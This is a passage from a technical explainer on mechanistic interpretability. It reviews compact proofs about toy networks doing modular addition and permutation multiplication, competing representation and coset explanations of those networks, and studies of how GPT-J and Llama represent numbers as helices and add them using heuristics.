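| −30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.13 |
| The other seven | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The areas add up to about 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the integral. With 24 neurons, the total is 0.68.

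The same integral explains the factor 4/3π² in the ReLU proof from *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, where each neuron has two independent random phases. If the phases are equal, a neuron's average contribution is twice the integral divided by 2π, which is (2/3π)|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)). The doubling arises because that network adds its two input waves instead of averaging them. If the phases are independent, their difference is also random, so the pizza factor averages to 2/π, and 2/3π × 2/π = 4/3π². This proof treats the neurons as random samples of the curve, while Yip and colleagues treat them as rectangles that cover it.

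### Actual error and proven error

To prove how far the rectangles can be from the integral, Yip and colleagues first split ReLU(x) into ½x + ½|x|. The ½x term integrates to zero for a neuron's main wave, and because it involves only weighted sums, its effects for a and b can be worked out separately. The proof therefore deals with the ½|x| term.

The curve in that half never has a slope steeper than 2, so at any point it differs from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to that neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases over all the rectangles, plus a term for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases, gives a limit on the total error. This limit holds for every a, b and c, and calculating it takes only one pass over the neurons. Trying every pair would mean running all 512 neurons 3,481 times.

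The researchers divided the errors by the average size of the integral. On this scale, describing the MLP as having no output would give an error of 1, so any error limit below 1 is informative.

| Frequency | Actual error | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The researchers tried every input and found that the errors are small enough to make the integral a very good description of this half of the MLP. The proven limits on the errors are more than ten times as large as the actual errors. By the compact-proof standard, the explanation is therefore incomplete, because the proof doesn't use whatever keeps the errors small.

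At frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring phases average 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons around the circle. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.049, so the spacing is nearly as irregular as if the phases were random. But 116 equally strong neurons with random phases would have an average error of about 0.26, at least five times the actual error. The trained phases and strengths must therefore offset one another in a way that the gaps alone do not reveal. Yip and colleagues point to overlapping rectangles, whose errors partly cancel where a crowded stretch lies next to a sparse one, but they had no efficient way to calculate this cancellation.

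Later work on squaring neurons suggests a way to prove a tighter bound. He and colleagues require the doubled and quadrupled phases to be balanced, which is a much weaker condition than even spacing. The |x| half has the same two sources of error, plus much smaller ones at six times the phase and beyond. Measuring the balance takes only one pass over the neurons, so a proof based on it could probably come much closer to the actual error with little extra computation. If so, most of the gap between the proven bound and the actual error comes from the method of proof rather than from unexplained behavior in the network.

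The proof is also narrower than those of Gross and colleagues. It bounds the error in one part of the MLP's output, not the number of sums the whole network gets right. It leaves out the biases, the connection that bypasses the MLP, and whatever the ½x half adds in practice. Without the split into two halves, the method's best error bound for frequency 12 was larger than the integral itself, which is too loose to show that the neurons approximate it.

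### How many networks fit

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks of this kind. In 100 of them, each neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency (ignoring neurons whose largest component was a constant). In another 27, fewer than ten neurons broke this pattern. The researchers examined only the first group further, and in 78 of those 100 networks the phase-doubling rule held at every main frequency with an R² above 0.9. They therefore found that the rule held this well in about half of the 151 networks, although all were meant to learn the same task from the same kind of data.

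The phases counted as evenly spread in 54 of the 100 networks. This is a weak test, because it only requires the average gap to exceed the standard deviation of the gaps, and the two are about equal for random phases. The direct measurement of error is more convincing. The 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and every measured error was below 0.1 for 295 of them (82%). The median proven limit on the error in those cases was 47% of the size of the integral.

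Noisy training data would probably make the fit worse. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that output phases generally deviate more from the phase-sum rule as the share of wrong answers in the training data rises.

### A small residual that changes the formula

Although a single frequency dominates most neurons, the logits show that the other frequencies should not be treated as noise. The network has constant attention and the integral leads to the pizza formula, so that formula should describe the logits well. But Yip and colleagues found that it has an R² of 0.86, while the clock formula, which lacks the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, has an R² of 0.98. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, but only after reducing their network's embedding to a single circle.

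The researchers split the ReLU again and kept only the |x| half's contribution to the logits. The pizza formula then had an R² of 0.99 and the clock formula 0.85. So the |x| half does carry out the pizza algorithm, and something in the ½x half makes the total look like the clock algorithm.

That something is a second, weaker wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. Neurons of frequency 12 have one at 24, and neurons of frequency 22 have one at 15, which is the same as 44 modulo 59. Its phase is twice the neuron's main phase plus half a turn. If the second wave is β times as strong as the first, it adds this to the preactivation:

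−β cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)

The main wave needs the bend in the ReLU to double its angle. The second wave already has the doubled angle that the output weights pick up, so the ½x half simply passes it on. Summed over the phases, it contributes

−(π/2)β cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

to the score of answer c. This is the same correction that Zhong and colleagues had noticed in the partner circles of their network.

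A very small second wave is enough. Suppose that β is 0.14. The second wave then accounts for only 2% of the variance in the preactivation, but its contribution to the logits has an amplitude of 0.22, a third of the main wave's 2/3. The next table shows what this does to the height of the peak at the right answer, relative to a pizza's highest peak:

| Distance between a and b on the circle | Pizza | Correction | Total |
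|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 60° | 0.87 | −0.17 | 0.70 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With the correction, the height of the peak depends much less on the distance between the numbers. For logits with exactly this mixture, the clock formula would have an R² of 0.98 and the pizza formula 0.89, close to what the researchers measured. A 2% residual in the neurons can therefore reverse which formula better describes the output.

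The second wave makes less difference to accuracy. Yip and colleagues note that the network would still work with the |x| half alone, much as Zhong and colleagues' finished network barely needed its partner circles. A researcher who measured only accuracy would therefore have good reason to discard the second wave, even though it is needed to predict the logits.

The second wave also fits the integral account. With it included, the same change of variable still gives cos(w(a + b − c)) multiplied by a factor that depends only on a − b. The second wave changes that factor but not the position of the peak.

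In the larger set of networks, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one in about 84% of neurons. In the network they studied most closely, the researchers also found one regular relationship among the third-strongest waves but none among the fourth-strongest. The residual at that point may be noise, or at least they had no formula for it.

### Proofs for larger models

Researchers have since extended compact proofs to networks that carry out other group operations, such as combining permutations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes criteria for judging mechanistic explanations and presents compact proofs as a way to grade any such explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. But someone has to write each proof by hand for a particular network and task, which is not practical when the network is a language model.

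*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct a model's internal states at many layers from one short list of active features. In principle, a general recipe could turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The recipe follows the error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error from that layer

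where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 in each of four layers, an error from before the first layer could grow 81-fold. This is the same compounding that Gross and colleagues met in four matrices. In TinyStories-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories, the limits were informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

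Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because applying a ReLU to their sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each one and adding the results. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied only about 30% of the total input at a typical neuron. Penalizing this overlap during training raised the share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without a penalty. The penalty makes the features easier to reason about separately, but the researchers still do not expect an informative limit for a full model.

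In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) seek a weaker guarantee, which lets them prove results about real language models. They study networks trained to stand in for part of a model, such as sparse autoencoders, which rebuild one layer's internal state from a few active features. They prove a bound on how far the stand-in can differ from the original when someone replaces words in a given sentence with synonyms. The bound covers one layer and the variants of one sentence, whereas Gross and colleagues' proofs cover every possible input.

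They also searched for inputs that make the difference as large as possible, so the true worst case must lie between the largest difference they found and the limit they proved. In GPT-2, both figures rise in later layers, so the stand-ins there are less faithful, and a better proof could not change that. With the proved limit alone, it would be unclear whether a high figure came from a weak explanation or a weak proof.

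Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with the proof in mind cut its proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features were certain to remain in the top 20 after synonym changes. The autoencoder may not be the cause, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's own next-word prediction in 21% of cases.

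## Networks that multiply permutations: two explanations of the same weights

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects in a row, and doing one permutation after another has the same effect as a single permutation. Small networks can learn to find that single permutation, much as they learn modular addition. Two teams trained the same kind of network on this task but reached incompatible explanations of how it works, each with seemingly strong evidence. A third team then tested the explanations with compact proofs, a method that requires assuming the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out.

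### Rearranging three objects

Three objects have six arrangements: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. Each arrangement can name the permutation that produces it from ABC, so BAC means "swap the first two places" and CBA means "swap the first and last places". Doing CBA and then BAC turns ABC into CBA and then into BCA. Doing them in the opposite order gives CAB, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

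Permutations form a group, which is a set whose members combine in pairs to give another member, with one member that changes nothing and a way to undo each of the others. The numbers modulo p form a group too. A representation gives every member of a group a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined member:

| | BAC | CBA | BAC × CBA = BCA |
|---|---|---|---|
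| Row 1 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |

In a product, the permutation applied first goes on the right. Each entry of a permutation's matrix is a simple function of the permutation. For example, the entry in row 3, column 1 is 1 if the permutation moves the first object to the third place, and 0 otherwise.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angle wa, and their entries are cos(wa), sin(wa) and −sin(wa). Any weighted sum of these entries is a shifted cosine, so a neuron with one frequency corresponds, in a permutation network, to a neuron whose weights are a weighted sum of the entries of one representation.

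The three-by-three matrices above still contain a redundant part, since no permutation changes the sum of the three coordinates. Removing it leaves two-by-two matrices that rotate or reflect an equilateral triangle. These can't be split into smaller representations, so mathematicians call this representation irreducible. Another irreducible representation is the sign, which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

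Most of the research uses five objects, which have 120 permutations and seven irreducible representations. The counterpart of the triangle is the "standard" representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. A weighted sum of the 16 entries in such a matrix would explain 16/120, or about 13%, of the variance in random weights.

### The explanation through representations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. They proposed that it combines permutations a and b in three steps:

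1. The embeddings turn a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply these matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights calculate the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹.

The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. With the three-by-three matrices, the trace is the number of objects that c puts in the same place as ab does. For modular addition, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found is a special case.

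The network mainly used the standard representation and the sign, which together fitted it well:

| Part of the network | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Input weights | almost 100% |
| Responses of the 119 "standard" neurons | 88% |
| Responses of the 7 "sign" neurons | 99.9% |
| Output weights | 94% |
| Logits | 85% |

The other two neurons never fired. Removing the standard representation of ab from the neurons' responses raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, far worse than the 4.79 from guessing. Replacing the logits with the two traces lowered the loss by 70%, but this is weak evidence, as it was for modular addition. Chughtai and colleagues found similar fits in MLPs and transformers trained on seven different groups.

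The second step is the weak point. Only 11% of the variance in the standard neurons' responses came from the part that depends on ab. The researchers could recover the matrix ρ(ab) from that part almost exactly, but this doesn't show that the neurons multiplied anything, because a network with these output weights would need something like ρ(ab) to get the answers right, whatever its method.

### The explanation through cosets

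Sort the six permutations of three objects by where they send the first object:

| A ends up first | A ends up second | A ends up third |
|---|---|---|
| ABC, ACB | BAC, CAB | BCA, CBA |

The permutations in the first column leave A where it is. They form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one, and the three columns are its cosets. Sorting the permutations by which object ends up in a given place also produces cosets, but generally different ones. These cosets have exact boundaries, unlike the approximate cosets in modular addition, which were runs of neighboring numbers.

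In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design to multiply permutations of five objects and another 100 to multiply permutations of six. They plotted each input's contribution to a neuron's preactivation and saw only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

Such a neuron can help to answer a question like "does A end up last?" The first permutation moves A to some place, and the second moves the object in some place to the end. A ends up last exactly when these two places are the same. Suppose the neuron gives the three places the values 2, 0 and −2. Its preactivation is the value of the place A moves to minus the value of the place that supplies the last object, so it is zero whenever A ends up last. In half of the other cases the preactivation is positive, the neuron fires, and its output weights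 lower the score of every answer with A at the end. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers the remaining cases. With five objects there are 25 such questions, and together their answers identify the permutation without any matrix multiplication.

Stander and colleagues measured how well neurons fit this description by adding up the variance of the contributions within each coset and dividing the total by the overall variance. A neuron that is constant on every coset scores 0, while random weights would score about 2 or more. They searched all 156 subgroups for the best match to each neuron. More than 99% of neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those scored below 0.000001. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more changed nothing in 126 of the 128 networks, and the other two remained at least 98% accurate.

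Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value. This cut the loss from 0.000002 to less than a trillionth, which makes sense if each neuron is half of a switch and the absolute value supplies the other half. They argued that the representation account does not predict this. They also found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where the "matrices" are single numbers and the two explanations coincide.

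### Why both explanations fitted

If a neuron's weights depend only on where the first object goes, each is a weighted sum of the entries in the first column of the permutation's matrix. If the values also average zero, as 2, 0 and −2 do, the redundant part of the matrices contributes nothing. The same weights are then exactly constant on cosets and exactly fit one irreducible representation.

The logits do not distinguish between the two explanations either. The number of objects that a candidate puts in the right place is both a count of shared cosets and a trace. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this, so the 85% fit to the logits supports their explanation and its rival equally.

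However, neither description implies the other. A weighted sum of the standard representation's 16 entries can take a different value for every permutation, so the representation account doesn't explain why there are only a handful of values. Conversely, a list that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations. For one subgroup of 12 permutations, the list that marks its members is 44% standard, 44% another representation and 11% sign. Each trained neuron nevertheless used only one representation, and Stander and colleagues could only guess why.

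### One circuit behind both descriptions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, proved that any list of weights that fits both descriptions has the form

u(g) = a · ρ(g)b

Here b is one of a finite set of vectors that the matrices permute. For three objects, these can be the corners of the triangle. The permutation g moves corner b to ρ(g)b, and the weight measures how far along a fixed line with direction a the corner ends up. The researchers recovered a tetrahedron from a network's weights for four objects, and an icosahedron for the even permutations of five objects.

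They also found out how the neurons work together. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every combination of a starting place and a final place, and all of them measure along the same line, so they all give the places the same values. Take CBA followed by BAC again, with the values 2, 0 and −2. After CBA, object C is in the first place. The candidate answer CBA would have C end up first, and since BAC swaps the first two places, C would have to be in the second place now. The difference in value is 2 − 0 = 2, so a neuron fires and counts against that candidate. Here are the differences for all six candidates:

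| Candidate | First object | Second object | Third object | Penalty after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCA (right) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CBA | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| ACB | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ABC | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| BAC | 0 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| CAB | 2 | −4 | 2 | 4 |

The differences in each row add up to zero, because the places the objects are in and the places they would have to be in are the same three places. So if any difference in a row is not zero, at least one is positive. Every wrong answer therefore gets a penalty, and the right answer gets none.

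Every other pair of permutations produces the same six penalties, but for different candidates. Wu and colleagues call this symmetry bi-equivariance. The score of candidate c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, where a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ are the permutations that undo a and b, so the correct answer outscores the runner-up by the same margin for every pair. If a network follows the circuit exactly, checking one pair is therefore enough to verify all of them.

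The circuit's size explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation much more often than a second one with matrices of the same size. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other, because the smallest suitable sets of vectors have five and ten members respectively.

The circuit also explains why the absolute value works so well. The ½x half of each ReLU cancels out because the differences add up to zero, so switching to the absolute value simply doubles the penalties. This doesn't require cosets. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add modulo 53, a group with no subgroups that could supply useful cosets:

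| Intervention | Accuracy, five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.9% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.7% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.9% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83% |

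Every intervention had the same kind of effect on both tasks. The results are poor evidence for the coset explanation because networks that cannot be using cosets also pass these tests, though different results could have counted against the explanation.

### Turning the explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues then used each explanation to prove a lower bound on accuracy. They first built an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculated the margin by which it scores the correct answer above the others for each pair. They then proved a limit on how far the original network's scores can be from the idealized ones. The original network must be right on every pair whose margin exceeds that limit.

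For 100 networks trained on five objects, trying all 14,400 pairs took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. The proof based on the unified account took 0.75 seconds and gave a mean lower bound of 50.4%, while the proof based on cosets alone gave a bound of 0% for every network. The threefold speedup should grow with the size of the group, because the computation needed to try every pair grows with the cube of the number of permutations and the computation needed for the proof grows with the square. But these times exclude finding the vectors and lines in each network, which the researchers did several times per network, keeping the version that gave the best bound.

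The mean bound was 50.4%, but the bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for roughly half. Inspection showed that a different 45 networks did not fit the unified account. The 55 that did fit had a mean bound of 91.7%, which accounts for the entire overall mean, so the bounds for the rest were essentially zero.

The account failed for 48% of networks trained on four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. Some of these networks had neurons that measured along different lines, so the differences no longer had to cancel. They also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. In others, some combinations of places had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that such a network approximates the full sum, much as the neurons in modular addition approximate an integral.

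All the networks they examined, including those nobody could explain, had neurons that followed a single representation and were nearly constant on cosets. The unexplained networks therefore scored high on both older measures. The proofs distinguished these networks from the others better because they penalized everything the explanation left open, including how the neurons work together, which no fit to a single neuron can measure.

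The 0% bound for the coset explanation does not refute it. The explanation does not specify which values a neuron gives to the cosets and describes little about the output weights, so Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for both in their proof. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary and regard a poor bound as only weak evidence against an explanation. They also could not get a useful bound from the representation explanation, because it does not specify how the neurons multiply matrices.

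### Results since then

A 2026 theorem supports part of the unified account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* considers squaring neurons with small initial outputs, trained on the complete table of any finite group. It proves that, in a close approximation to this training, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation and weights of the form a · ρ(g)b. A matrix version of the phase-sum rule, which Wu and colleagues had observed in ReLU networks, ties the output weights to the input weights. But the theorem allows any vector b, and for most vectors the weights would take a different value for every permutation. The theorem therefore explains the representations but not the cosets. The cosets may come from ReLU, as the plateaus of the square-wave networks seem to, but nobody has shown this.

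Chughtai and colleagues found that the representations a network uses, and the order in which they appear, vary from one training run to the next. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) studies networks that combine longer sequences and finds more regularity, with the most important representations appearing first.

An online post, *How a network learns a finite group*, compares the original two explanations on a pair of groups with 104 members each, which have different subgroups but identical traces for their representations. The author found that a network's internal state reveals the coset of the answer no better than the representations it uses would. Wu and colleagues' account also predicts this result, because the representations in their circuit already contain the cosets. The test covered only subgroups for which the two ways of sorting into cosets agree, while most of Stander and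 colleagues' neurons used subgroups for which they differ. The two groups differed most clearly in training, where the transformer learned one in 129 of 138 runs and the other in 112, and neither explanation predicts that difference.

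## Numbers as a helix in language models

The networks in the previous sections each learned only one small task. A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and it uses the same weights for many other purposes, so a short formula is unlikely to describe the weights. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for a formula in the models' internal states instead. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B answered 77.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0%. Most of the detailed results are for GPT-J, because its MLPs have the simplest design.

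All three models read each of these numbers as a single token. In GPT-J, each token's internal state is a list of 4,096 values, and the researchers wanted to know how these values depend on the number.

### A line and four circles

Two patterns suggested a formula. When the researchers took the Fourier transform of GPT-J's states across the numbers from 0 to about 360, there were peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. (A wave's period is the number of steps it takes to repeat.) The states also had a roughly straight trend from 0 to 99, with a sudden jump at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns:

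state(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

A line with one circle makes an ordinary helix, the shape of a corkscrew. The researchers call the shape used here, a line with four circles, a generalized helix. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, the circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 100 gives the rough size. B(a) contains nine basis functions, one for the line and two for each circle, but sin(2πa/2) is zero at every whole number, so only eight contribute. The matrix C sets how strongly each function contributes to each value in the state.

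The peaks alone would be poor evidence for this formula. The one at period 2 disappeared when the researchers analyzed 361 numbers instead of 360. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in counts of how often each number occurs in training text. The researchers also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10, but a simple classifier did no better than guessing when it predicted a number's last digit from the LSTM's embedding. With the transformer's embeddings, the classifier scored 85 on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect. A peak shows that the average embedding differs between last digits. If numbers with the same last digit are widely scattered, the groups can still overlap too much for a classifier to tell them apart.

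To fit the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark first reduced the states to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. This loses nothing at the first number's token, where there are only 100 different states because the model processes text from left to right and the second number comes later. They then used linear regression to find the nine coefficients for each dimension that minimized the squared error, and converted the result back to 4,096 values.

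### Testing the fit inside the model

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model is working on 52 + 8. The researchers replace its state at the token 52 with the state it had at the token 30 when it was working on 30 + 8. If this state carries the information that the model uses to add, the logit for 38 should rise. To test the helix, they insert the state that the helix formula gives for 30 instead of the real one. The score is the average rise in the logit for the corresponding answer over 100 pairs of problems that the model normally gets right.

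They repeated this for five other tasks and compared the helix with three other descriptions. The table gives GPT-J's scores, each at its best layer:

| Task | Full state | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine principal components | Polynomial with nine terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
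| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the full state, compared with 74% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial.

The first nine principal components are a demanding baseline because no other nine directions can explain more of the variance in the states. The helix therefore cannot have a higher R², but it has a larger effect on the answer. This means that the directions in which the states vary most are not quite the ones that addition depends on. A researcher who compared the two descriptions by R² alone would have chosen the principal components, despite their smaller effect on the answer.

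The line contributes little, perhaps because the circle of period 100 can capture much of the same upward trend. As the calculation for p = 97 showed, a single wave explains about 61% of the variance in an evenly rising list. The line is more useful for answers, which go up to 198, because numbers such as 38 and 138 are at the same point on all four circles and only the line separates them.

Nine functions might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several controls:

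- They fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%. It still beat the principal components, so it had not just memorized the states of individual numbers.
- They shuffled the order of the numbers and fitted the helix again. The shuffled version has the same functions and as many coefficients, but it had practically no effect on the answers.
- They fitted a line and the circle of period 100 to all numbers that do not end in 3, then checked where 3, 13, 23 and so on would fall. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95.
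- They removed the helix's directions from the state. This harmed addition about as much as removing the whole state.

The shuffled control serves the same purpose as the random-weight baseline for single cosines. Nine functions explain less than a tenth of the variance in 100 randomly ordered values, so flexibility cannot account for the result. But shuffling destroys every pattern at once, so fitting circles with other periods, such as 3, 7 and 11, would be a more specific test of whether 2, 5, 10 and 100 are the right periods.

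The helix does worse than the principal components on the last three tasks in the table, and on division it only ties with the polynomial. For a × 1.5, it has 66% of the effect of the full state. As Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge, the states must therefore contain something that these tasks use and the helix leaves out. Even for addition, the score measures only how much the right answer's logit rises, not whether it becomes higher than every other answer's.

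### From two helices to their sum

The helix describes how the models store numbers, but not how they add them. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers using the clock algorithm from the small transformers, in four steps. GPT-J places a and b on helices. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

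At the last token, the state in some layers is described better by the helix for a + b, with nine functions, than by 27 principal components. The researchers then measured how much of GPT-J they needed to keep:

| Part of GPT-J | What they kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 20 of 448 | 84% of the effect of all heads |
| The same 20 heads | 16 of them limited to the helices they seem to handle | almost 80% of the effect of the 20 |
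| MLPs | 11 of 28 | 95% of the effect of all MLPs |
| Neurons | 4,587, or about 1% | correct answers on 80% of prompts |
| The same neurons | formulas in place of their preactivations | about 75% of the performance with the real values |

Each percentage in the second and fifth rows is a share of the result in the row above, so the losses compound. The 20 heads with restricted roles have about two thirds of the effect of all 448 heads. Similarly, the neuron formulas would give correct answers on about 60% of prompts.

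These formulas use shifted cosines again. A neuron's preactivation is approximately

Σ_t [c_t t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)]

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the four periods. That makes 27 constants per neuron: three slopes, 12 amplitudes and 12 shifts. The fits are better for neurons with a larger effect on the answer. Up to layer 18, the neurons mainly read waves in a and b, and from layer 19 they mainly read waves in a + b.

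The formulas take a + b as given, so they can describe neurons that receive the sum but cannot explain how the model computes it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs multiply waves, as in the clock account of the small transformers, but they could not find this calculation in the model. Multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b produces a wave in a − b as well as one in a + b. The formulas have no term for a − b, which could account for some of the missing performance.

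The helix for a + b is also weaker evidence for the clock than it seems, because a model that stores every number as a helix will probably store the answer as one too, whatever method it used. In permutation networks, recovering the matrix of the answer likewise did not show that the neurons had multiplied matrices. The evidence is weaker still for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix describes its input numbers well, but the helix for a + b has less effect at the last token than in the other two models. Llama's MLPs are gated, which means they multiply two sets of values together, and the researchers think this may let the model use other methods.

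The wave description helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 have the same values for any two answers that differ by 10. If all four waves count equally, the right answer scores 4 and an answer that is off by 10 scores 3.81, while no answer with the wrong last digit scores more than 1.5. GPT-J's logits also tend to fall as the answers get larger, which explains why it is more often too low than too high. The researchers also checked whether GPT-J was failing to carry, and found that answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

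They also tested whether a model could add numbers without representing them on circles. A straight line fitted to GPT-J's states for 0 to 99 had an R² of 0.997. But adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J. If the R² refers to positions along the line, the typical error is about 1.6, or 5% of the numbers' standard deviation, which is large enough to give the wrong number.

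### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They concluded that such models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a simple rule, rather than with a general algorithm. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and others fire because of features such as the last digit of one of the numbers. Each neuron changes the logits slightly, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest logit.

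Their main results are for Llama 3 8B, with numbers up to 300 and all four arithmetic operations. They used activation patching to find the important attention heads, kept those and all the MLPs, and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 on a scale where 1 is the full model. The score is based on the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit, not on accuracy, so a circuit could score 0.96 even if a wrong answer had a slightly higher logit every time.

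Within the middle and late MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers inspected many of them and drew up a list of rules:

- A number or the result falls within a certain range.
- It leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- Its digits match a pattern, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- The two numbers are equal.
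- In division, the result is one of a few particular values.

An automated procedure then compared each neuron with each rule. If 1,000 prompts fit a rule, for example, the procedure took the 1,000 prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted the neuron as a match if at least 600 of them fit the rule. For rules about the result, it first multiplied the neuron's activity by how much the neuron's output weights favored the right answer. The procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule.

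This figure measures how many neurons match a rule, not how fully the rules describe their behavior, since up to 40% of a neuron's strongest responses can break the rule it matches. Some rules are also easy to match by chance. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron whose responses are unrelated to evenness would still overlap with that rule by about 50%. There are also many rules to match, with 83 remainder rules for each number and another 83 for the result. Nikankin and colleagues chose the 60% threshold by estimating the false matches by hand. Running the same search with the prompts shuffled, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for the helix, would show how many matches these rules produce by chance.

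Two ablation experiments provide better evidence. In one, the researchers switched off all the neurons that matched a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on prompts that fit the rule, and usually fell less on other prompts. In the other, they switched off the neurons that best matched the rules that applied to a given prompt. This hurt performance much more than switching off equally many neurons whose rules did not apply. The rules therefore help to predict which neurons matter for which prompts. But the researchers did not replace the neurons' activity with the rules in either experiment, so it is unclear how accurate addition would be with the rules alone.

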